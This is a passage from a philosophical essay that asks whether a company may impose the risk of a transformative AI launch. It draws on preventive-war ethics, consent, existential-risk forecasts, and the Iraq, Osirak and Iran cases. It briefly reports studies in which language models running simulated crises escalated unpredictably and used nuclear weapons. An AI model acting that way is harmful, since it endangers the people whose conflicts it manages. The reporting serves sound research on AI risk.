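All these ways of becoming liable require a person to have done something, even if he has only made a decision. A natural pandemic has no attacker who could be liable. Someone who has started making a pathogen for an attack may well be liable, but this justifies force against him and not against the rest of the world. The leaders who will start a war in twenty years may not yet be in power, so they may not have done anything that would make them liable.

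A failed AI launch would harm everyone, whatever they had done. If 10,000 people around the world were now preparing mass murder, they would account for only 100 of the 80 million expected deaths from a launch with a 1 per cent transition risk.

Defenders may also harm bystanders as a side effect. Rodin explains that an air strike on a sufficiently important military target may be permissible even if it will foreseeably kill civilians nearby. But the strike is aimed at people liable to attack. A launch meant to prevent a natural pandemic isn't aimed at anyone, so everyone it endangers is a bystander. The company cannot call this self-defence or the defence of others in the sense that makes harm easier to justify.

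It could instead offer a lesser-evil justification, like the one for locking up the boy in the Future Killer Case, and accept the lower limit on transition risk that comes with it. But McMahan thinks we would owe the boy compensation, and a launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

A company might object that exposing people to a small risk is not the same as harming them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, takes up Robert Nozick's 1974 question of whether a slight chance of a harm violates your rights if the harm itself would. If it always does, I may not drive through your town. If it does so only above some probability, theories of rights give no principled way to choose that threshold.

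One way out is that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair arrangement that benefits them. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they all get to travel. A company could similarly argue that the people at risk from AI are also the people it would protect.

### The surgery case

This argument has force. Hansson describes a factory whose neighbours bear all the health risks of its pollution but get only a small share of the profits. He also imagines a gas leak at a chemical plant. The managers could send in a repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 people to a 0.1 per cent risk of death each. Sending in the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair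 to place nearly the whole risk on one man. AI's defenders can reply that a launch would not single anyone out in this way, and that everyone might gain from it.

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery depends on this match between risk and benefit. But surgeons also need the patient's consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this requirement gives a single patient a veto over some interventions, even against the will of many experts. If an operation is likely to give a competent woman many more years, that is a reason to offer it to her, but a surgeon who operates after she has refused still wrongs her.

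The surgery case also has only one patient, whereas people differ in how much they stand to gain from a launch, as Bostrom accepts. We can estimate this roughly with his assumptions about lifespan and safety research that removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. A frail person with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year would do better with an immediate launch than with a slightly later one if the transition risk is below about 50 per cent. For a healthier person with a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of death, the transition risk would have to be below about 4 per cent.

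A closer medical comparison would be a ward where the surgeon can operate only on all the patients at once. Some patients will die within months without the operation, while others have a mild form of the disease and could safely wait ten years for a better surgeon. The dying patients can fairly complain that they may die because the others refuse. Most people would still think the surgeon may not operate on those who refuse. He owes the dying patients whatever help he can give them separately, but their illness does not entitle him to risk the other patients' lives.

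Frail people may not want to gamble. Bostrom says people's stated preferences may not match their narrow interests, since an old man with a beloved grandchild might prefer to wait. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value their lives. It also suggests that people who decide for others can misjudge what those others would accept, though giving up a month is not the same as risking death.

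Hansson doubts that questions of risk can be settled by hypothetical consent, which is the consent people would give if they thought rationally, because philosophers have never found one rule for dealing with risk that every rational person would adopt. An example from Bostrom supports this doubt. Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if losing meant immediate death, although the gamble leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Some might refuse even with an extra year or $10,000 added. Refusing is not obviously irrational, so even if hypothetical consent were enough to justify a launch, a company could not infer that consent from a rise in life expectancy.

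### What collective consent would need

Requiring every person's consent would stop almost everything. Hansson says that under such a rule you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke affects my health, leaving us with a "society of stalemates". Häggström accepts that the medical rule does not fit projects of this size. His nearest comparison is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, which could also affect virtually everyone. No such project can go ahead if each person has a veto, but without vetoes some people will face its effects without having agreed, and on Hansson's view we should not call this informed consent.

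Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. In his reply to Bostrom, he calls agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum before anyone builds superintelligent AI. He wrote in an earlier paper that this would take democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, and the test went ahead. They were right, but the project was secret, so they could not have asked the public, and most of the people who would have died if they were wrong had no part in the decision.

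A world vote on AI would be difficult to organise, and the options offered would matter. If a company asked people only to accept or reject a finished plan, voters could not ask for slower development, or for more spending on vaccines instead. Many people also live under governments that do not hold free elections. Children, who make up nearly a third of the world's population and would have the most years to lose, could not vote, and neither could future generations.

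Even if 60 per cent of the world's eight billion people agreed to a launch in a fair vote, 3.2 billion would not have agreed. People often have to accept risks that they voted against, such as those from a nearby power station. But they can usually move away or try to win the next election, and after a launch that killed everyone they could do neither. A majority vote would give the launch much more legitimacy than a company's own decision, but it would not make the people who voted against it liable to harm, so the company would still need a lesser-evil justification for the risk to them.

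## How well threats that do not yet exist can be predicted

Anyone who offers a lesser-evil justification has to show that the harm they cause would avert a much greater one, which requires a forecast if the greater harm is years away. The second question that divides writers on prevention is whether anyone can make such forecasts well enough. Many people who oppose preventive war in practice would accept it against a guilty enemy if they were sure the attack was coming.

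### The evidence a preventive war needs

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Randall Dipert (2006) argues that most of the dispute is about evidence. Traditional just war theorists list the facts that must hold before a war is just, but say little about how well a government must know them.

Dipert imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. The police will not help. You learn from a delivery man that the neighbour now has a weapon that could kill you all without warning, and you cannot disable it without probably killing him. Dipert thinks that if you know all this well enough, you may attack first, even though the neighbour might wait a month. He also thinks a government would probably have a duty to strike now if it knew with the certainty of a mathematical proof that another state would attack in two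 years, and if waiting would only lead to more deaths.

Real governments never have that kind of certainty, so Dipert asks for strong, objective grounds to believe that the threat endangers the nation's existence, that an attack will eventually come, that it will be unjust, and that waiting would seriously increase the danger. The evidence of the enemy's hostility and weapons must make the threat "all but certain". The government also needs good reason to trust its sources, based on how often they have been right.

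On this view, imminence is a sensible rule of thumb. Waiting usually lets people learn more and catch some of their own mistakes, so the earlier they strike, the better their evidence has to be.

Dipert is fairly optimistic that governments can get evidence of a coming attack. Rulers used to go to war because of hand-carried letters that might have been forged, whereas modern governments have satellites and can intercept messages. They may therefore have better evidence that an attack is coming than those rulers had that one had already happened. But satellite photographs of missiles don't show whether a government will decide to attack five years from now.

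His standard is also harder to meet than it looks, because all four beliefs have to be true. If each is 90 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 66 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of all four, a government would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each.

Dipert used computer simulations to estimate how accurate a policy of prevention would need to be. Two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other, and some could strike when their opponent was about to attack. These players often did better than players who only retaliated, and with some settings the two sides together suffered less destruction. Total destruction increased once mistaken strikes rose much above 10 per cent of cases. Dipert suggests that a government might need to be right about nine times in ten, though he says this figure depends heavily on how much harm war is assumed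 to do.

In the simulations, however, the programmer decides how often a player is mistaken. A real government does not know its own error rate, which depends heavily on how rare real attackers are. Suppose that five out of every hundred hostile states would attack, and that an intelligence service correctly identifies 90 per cent of those five and 90 per cent of the others. On average it would accuse 4.5 states that would attack and 9.5 that would not, so if every accusation led to war, about two-thirds of the wars would be mistakes. To keep the mistakes to one war in ten, the service could wrongly accuse only about one in 190 of the states that would not attack.

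### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it had restarted its nuclear programme. They expressed "high confidence" that Iraq's forbidden weapons programmes were continuing. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq the next month, made hundreds of visits and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

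The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched Iraq for more than a year. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical shells, but it also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

Dipert points out that a false belief can still have been reasonable. He thinks it was highly rational in 2003 to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons. But he doubts that chemical weapons alone were a serious enough threat, and he says the evidence about biological and nuclear weapons was almost certainly not strong enough. So although Dipert thinks some preventive wars are right, the weapons did not justify the Iraq war by his standard. He leaves open whether there were other good reasons for it.

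The intelligence agencies had the least evidence about Saddam's intentions, which mattered most. In the same 2002 assessment, they reported low confidence about when he would use such weapons and whether he would secretly attack the United States. A state that owns a weapon may never use it, so justifying a preventive war requires good evidence that it will.

Dipert suggests that a government should suspect its evidence is too weak if it cannot persuade friendly countries that have their own intelligence services. This is good advice, but allies can easily share the same mistake, and a second government that relies on the same source adds no evidence. Dipert thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland probably satisfied this check in 2003, despite the opposition of Germany, France and Russia. Yet much of the American case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector,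 whom German intelligence had questioned and who later admitted that he had lied.

### Calls for preventive war on the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Around that time, several prominent people in the West argued for fighting the Soviet Union before it became too strong. Before the test, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had suggested threatening war, and fighting one if necessary, to keep the bomb out of Soviet hands. In 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his remarks. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week.

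The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that war with the Russians was a question of when, not whether. Taken literally, this puts the probability of war at 100 per cent and leaves only the date open. He is also supposed to have asked why anyone who would bomb them tomorrow should not do it today, which is a reasonable question if the forecast is right.

The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953. According to Dipert, President Eisenhower quickly rejected an attack, mainly because he doubted that one attack could remove the threat for good. He also believed, unlike almost all of his advisers, that Soviet leaders could be deterred.

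The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having attacked the United States. This is strong evidence against the view, held by von Neumann among others, that an attack was nearly certain, but it is much weaker evidence against smaller risks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, forty peaceful years would still have been 67 per cent likely. At 5 per cent a year, they would have been 13 per cent likely, so the peaceful outcome doesn't tell us how great the danger was.

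### Why prevention hides its own mistakes

Suppose Eisenhower had attacked the Soviet Union and the attack had worked. Many millions of people would have died, and no Soviet attack on the United States would have followed. Supporters of the war would have called the absence of a Soviet attack proof that the war had succeeded, but there would have been no Soviet attack even if the war had been needless.

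A government can therefore check its forecasts only against the threats it left alone, and these are unrepresentative because it presumably acted on the ones that looked worst. Similarly, a doctor who operates on everyone she expects to fall ill learns what happens to the people she expected to stay healthy, but not whether the others needed surgery.

This also makes it hard to use history fairly. People remember that Britain and France failed to stop Hitler in 1936, because the war that followed was so terrible, but fewer remember the times a government waited and nothing happened. A preventive war that averted a disaster, meanwhile, would look to most people like simple aggression.

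Extinction is even harder to forecast usefully, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. One possible way around this is to ask the same people about many events, including some that will be settled soon, and see whether those who forecast the near events accurately agree about the distant ones.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried to predict threats that did not yet exist. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, mostly on political and economic questions over a couple of years or less.

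Hadshar explains in a summary written with the Institute that participants worked first alone and then in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they scored long-range forecasts partly by how well people predicted one another's answers.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

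| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The second column's figures for AI and nuclear weapons come from the specialists in those subjects who answered, only about thirty for AI and twelve for nuclear weapons. Superforecasters also gave a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe from a natural disease and 0.8 per cent from an engineered one.

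*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument changed few participants' minds. It suggests that they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, knowing that nobody would prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

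The forecasts varied widely around the medians. One reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that the middle 90 per cent of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI ran from about 0.0001 per cent to 37 per cent. The experts were not a random sample, and half of them dropped out. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters.

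Another reader noticed that in a separate survey, the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, than when asked for percentages. An Institute employee thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views on these subjects and superforecasters are more used to reasoning about probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter when the question is whether a risk is 0.4 or 3 per cent.

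The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI system did so in July 2025. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be. Individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change, though the median of all their forecasts did better than most individuals.

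The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but accuracy on the short-range questions was almost unrelated to people's views about catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill us and someone who thinks it almost certainly won't can have equally good records. The experts were less wrong about AI's progress, but this is not a strong reason to trust their forecasts of catastrophe more, because predicting that AI will become very capable is different from predicting that it will kill people.

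### Newer estimates

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts every month. The survey for May and June 2026 asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe on the tournament's scale before 2100. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at almost everything by 2030.

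*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, the median superforecaster 1 per cent and the American public 10 per cent. The expert and superforecaster estimates equal roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether such a forecast was accurate. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but a correct 20 per cent estimate would still leave an 80 per cent chance of that.

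In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year. This figure is unsuitable for calculating the risk of human extinction, which would involve a far larger death toll.

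Panels can differ widely even when they answer similar questions at about the same time. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. If those risks were independent, at least one such catastrophe would be about 85 per cent likely. The Institute's panel considered a milder event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and its answers imply only about a 16 per cent chance of one by 2031. The risks are not independent, and the 18 included slow harms such as inequality, but the gap is still large.

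The choice of average matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, but a mean of 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. A company calculating expected harm could honestly use either figure, but its estimate would be about three times higher with the mean.

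### Whether AI would prevent pandemics

These forecasts estimate how likely a pandemic is, but a defender of AI also has to show that AI would make one less likely or less deadly. Some evidence is encouraging. In 2023 Nicole Thadani and colleagues described a model called EVEscape. Using only data from before 2020, it predicted changes in the Covid virus about as accurately as large laboratory experiments did. Such predictions could help manufacturers update a vaccine before a new variant spreads.

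AI can also spot outbreaks. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to scan news reports, warned its clients about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. ProMED, a mailing list with human editors, had posted about the same cases the day before. Most governments did little for weeks after either warning.

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after large trials. AI would therefore help most if it could shorten testing and manufacture as well as design.

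Experts expect rapid AI progress to prevent many deaths from diseases that already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because most deaths from these diseases occur where health systems are poor. The forecast supports Bostrom's argument about illness better than it supports the case for AI as a defence against future pandemics.

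There are also fears that AI will help people cause epidemics. In the 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to estimate that certain kinds of AI help would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

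*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting basic laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. Forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the people with AI and 12 per cent of those without it to complete all the main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without, or about four people and five people. After seeing these results, the median forecaster lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

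The change was small, which was reasonable because the trial had so few successes that it could have missed a real effect, it tested beginners rather than trained scientists, and the models are now more than a year old. But the result shows that an AI system can do very well on a written test without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory.

AI could easily make natural pandemics less dangerous and engineered ones more so. Superforecasters in 2022 thought the two were about equally likely to cause a catastrophe. If AI halved the natural risk, the total risk would rise only if AI also raised the engineered risk by more than about 60 per cent. A fivefold rise in the engineered risk, like the one experts predicted for smaller epidemics, would more than double the total.

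In one scenario in the 2025 study, AI raised the yearly risk to 1.25 per cent, and two measures that do not need superintelligent AI brought it back down to 0.4 per cent. AI companies would have to make their safeguards harder to get around, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

### Whether AI would prevent wars

Most hopes that AI will help keep the peace concern information and negotiation. AI might search satellite pictures fast enough to check that a country was keeping to an arms treaty, or find terms that both sides could accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that an AI mediator had helped groups of British people find common ground on political questions. Participants preferred its summaries of their shared views to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But they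 were strangers discussing public policy and, unlike states, had no armies and little reason to deceive one another.

Language models have done less well in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries, which could negotiate, build up their forces or attack. All five models they tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly all of them.

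These results should worry anyone who wants to let AI command an army. They are weaker evidence about AI that advises human leaders, because it was clear to the models, or at least guessable, that nobody would die, and their designers had not trained them to keep the peace. Still, the two uses may be hard to keep separate. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), the barriers to building AI into nuclear command systems are falling significantly.

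There are also ways to reduce the danger of nuclear war without AI. In the 2024 nuclear study, the median expert thought that a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis would cut the risk by a quarter, and that this and five other policies together would halve it. The median expert gave the network only a 15 per cent chance of being adopted, or 25 per cent if somebody spent $500 million promoting it. A government that wants AI to prevent nuclear war should first explain why it has not built the network.

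### How the trade changes sign

The table below compares the chance that AI causes a disaster by 2100 with the chance that something else does. The last column shows how much of the other risk AI would have to remove to offset the risk it adds. Some of the figures for other causes are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another.

| Forecast | From AI | From other causes | Share AI must remove |
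|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022, catastrophe | 2.1% | 5.9% | 36% |
| Superforecasters, 2022, extinction | 0.38% | 0.09% | More than all of it |
| Experts, 2022, catastrophe | 12% | About 8% | More than all of it |
| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress, catastrophe | 2% | About 5% | About 40% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress, catastrophe | 10% | About 5% | More than all of it |

The superforecasters' figures could support accepting the risk from AI if we care about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, because the superforecasters think nuclear war is the greater danger. But they also think a nuclear war or a pandemic would almost certainly leave survivors, so their figures clearly weigh against accepting the risk from AI if we care about extinction.

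Even this depends on how the other risks are counted. The 0.09 per cent is the sum of the forecasters' figures for nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters. They separately put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1 per cent, and subtracting AI's 0.38 per cent leaves 0.62 per cent. On that figure, AI would have to remove about three-fifths of the other risk to offset the risk it adds. Nobody knows what the extra half a per cent consists of, so it is hard to say whether AI could prevent it.

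The 2026 experts' forecasts are awkward for a defender of AI. They look favourable only if progress is slow, when AI is merely a capable assistant and least likely to end war and disease. Rapid progress may make AI powerful enough to end them, but the experts estimate that AI would then add about eight percentage points of risk, compared with only about five from other causes. Their estimate of the risk from other causes is about the same in both cases, so they do not seem to expect rapid progress to make the rest of the world much safer. One reason for caution about these figures is that the categories overlap. Some of the experts thought AI was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, and one member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted wars fought with AI as AI catastrophes.

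A longer horizon strengthens the case for AI, because if AI ended the other risks for good, the benefit would continue after 2100. On the superforecasters' lower figure for extinction, the risk avoided would take about 330 years to match the risk taken. That is a short time if humanity might last for millions of years, but it is also a reason to spend some decades on safety first. If the background risk is this low and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, the ceiling in Binder's model falls to about 0.01 per cent.

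The forecasts may also understate the risk of a launch, because they include futures in which nobody builds very advanced AI. When the 2022 organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human workers would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 to 1 per cent, and the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

Refusing to build AI also relies on uncertain forecasts, as a defender of AI can fairly point out, but the two sides do not need equally good evidence. If the harm averted must be several times the harm caused, even the most favourable row of the table fails when the required ratio is above about 2.7. That row also assumes that AI would remove every other danger.

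## Whether waiting loses the last chance to act

Weak evidence is usually a reason to wait for better evidence, except when a government expects to lose its chance to act before that evidence arrives. Defenders of preventive action often grant that the threat is uncertain and some way off, but argue that the government must act anyway because the chance to do so will soon be gone. Writers on prevention disagree about how often waiting would lose that chance, and about how much the prospect of losing it justifies.

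### Strategic immunity

The argument is older than nuclear weapons. In 1914 German generals expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917, and thought that if war had to come, it should come before then.

Thomas Oakley gives a modern version of this argument in the Lieber Institute article that sets out his three conditions. A state may be producing weapons so fast that it will soon reach "strategic immunity", the point at which attacking it would do the attacker too much harm and deterrence would shift disastrously in its favour. On this view, force becomes necessary even if no attack is imminent, because delay removes the option of using it. Oakley borrows from the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who defended force against an enemy that has committed itself to an attack "in an ostensibly irrevocable way". Oakley thinks a state begins to commit itself in this way when it builds an arsenal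 that could destroy another country and has the intent and ability to use it.

This stretches Dinstein's idea well beyond his own example, the Japanese fleet sailing towards Pearl Harbor. A state that builds an arsenal has committed itself only to owning one, and it can reverse even that commitment, as South Africa did when it dismantled the six nuclear weapons it had built.

Strategic immunity is also hard to distinguish from ordinary deterrence. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme while it was still weak, but did not. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, surveys the cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and finds such attacks relatively rare. Most chances to strike have passed without an attack, and no nuclear attack has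 followed.

But the immunity that nuclear weapons give a country can do harm even if it never uses them. Russia's nuclear weapons are a large part of why no other country has sent its army to defend Ukraine. A government may reasonably fear a neighbour that can attack others without anyone daring to strike back. It should weigh that harm as serious but much smaller than the destruction of its cities.

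### What waiting is worth

A government that waits may learn that the threat was never real, or find a better way to deal with it. Some threats never form because a leader dies or changes his mind. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one choice cannot be undone and better information is coming, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own. Ordinary cost-benefit analyses tend to leave out this value.

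Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a hostile state means to launch an attack that would kill 20,000 people. A government could destroy the hostile state's weapons today in a strike that would kill 1,000. If the government waits two years, it will learn whether the hostile state means to attack, but by then the hostile state will have fortified its weapons, and a strike would kill 2,000.

| Choice | Expected deaths |
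|---|---|
| Strike now | 1,000 |
| Wait, with a later strike still possible | 400 |
| Wait, with no later strike possible | 4,000 |

The whole case for acting early depends on whether waiting would lose the option to strike later. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the threat is real, and that a strike would kill 1,000 people today or 2,000 later. If the government can still strike later, it will do so only if the threat is real, so waiting leads to an expected 400 deaths, fewer than the 1,000 from striking today. If the weapons will be out of reach in two years, waiting means accepting a 20 per cent chance of 20,000 deaths, or an expected 4,000, and the government does better to strike today.

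Striking early can make sense even if a later strike would still be possible, but only if the later strike would be much worse. Here it would have to kill more than 5,000 people, five times as many as a strike today. If the chance of an attack were only 10 per cent, it would have to kill more than ten times as many as a strike today. So an official who shows only that the enemy will be harder to attack next year has not justified striking now.

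Striking now can be the better choice even if the later option might remain. If there is a chance *s* that the option disappears, waiting leads to 400 + 3,600*s* expected deaths, which exceeds the 1,000 expected from striking now once *s* is above about 17 per cent. A government with good evidence of a one-in-four chance of losing the option would do better to strike now.

This result depends on how much the government will learn. If it learns nothing in two years, it will face the same decision, but a strike will cause twice the harm. The result also depends on counting every death equally. If the harm averted must again be five times the harm caused, the strike has to avert 5,000 expected deaths, and the attack threatens only 4,000. The strike is then impermissible even if this is the government's last chance, because losing the chance to act later affects when to act and does not lower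 the standard for acting.

### Osirak

The example also assumes that a strike ends the danger. Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak is the case both sides cite when they argue about whether it does.

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that it had to bomb the reactor before it started running, because bombing it afterwards could cause a meltdown. This was a real deadline with a fairly clear date. Israel had also tried diplomacy to delay the project, according to the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, and sabotage and assassination, according to HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*.

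The raid destroyed the reactor. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* challenges the usual view that the raid may have kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes one admirer of the raid, who wrote that it halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out".

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. The attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. She concludes that preventive attacks can increase the danger in the long run. Reiter adds that the reactor was not well equipped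 to make plutonium, so losing it probably delayed Iraq less than people assumed.

A defender of the raid can say that a working reactor would have tempted Saddam sooner or later, whatever he intended in 1981. Iraqi scientists may also have had reasons to describe their early work as peaceful. The defender can add that a ten-year delay was worth having, because by 1991 Iraq had lost a war and had to let inspectors in. That is true, but it was luck, since nobody planning the raid could have known that Saddam would invade Kuwait.

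The chance to bomb one Iraqi reactor safely ended in 1981, but for another decade it was still possible to stop Iraq from building a bomb. Iraq's secrecy did make the work harder to find. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly argues that attacks may halt a nuclear programme for a while, but can also drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. The brief warns that this is a particular risk with states whose programmes are already advanced.

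### The attacks on Iran

Iran's nuclear programme was much more advanced in 2025 than Iraq's had been in 1981. Shortly before the first attack, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, expressed alarm that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (UN News, 2025). He said only a diplomatic solution with inspections could restore trust.

On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to examine the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the inspectors have still not seen the plant. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

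The Israeli military called its attack preemptive. The American government claimed collective self-defence and cited its "vital" interest in eliminating Iran's nuclear programme (US Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, 2025). The lawyer Karnavas, defending action against Iran, wrote of a "narrowing window" but conceded that his argument might not satisfy a strict reading of the law.

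The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated against American forces and against countries that had taken no part, including Kuwait and Qatar (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). President Trump told Congress in a report that diplomacy had failed and the threat had become "untenable" (White House, 2026).

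Article 51 requires states that use force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council. The US Mission to the United Nations reported the attack in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026). In it, Ambassador Michael Waltz called the attack the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" and said it also defended Israel. He wrote that any judgement of imminence had to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979, and that his government had exhausted peaceful measures.

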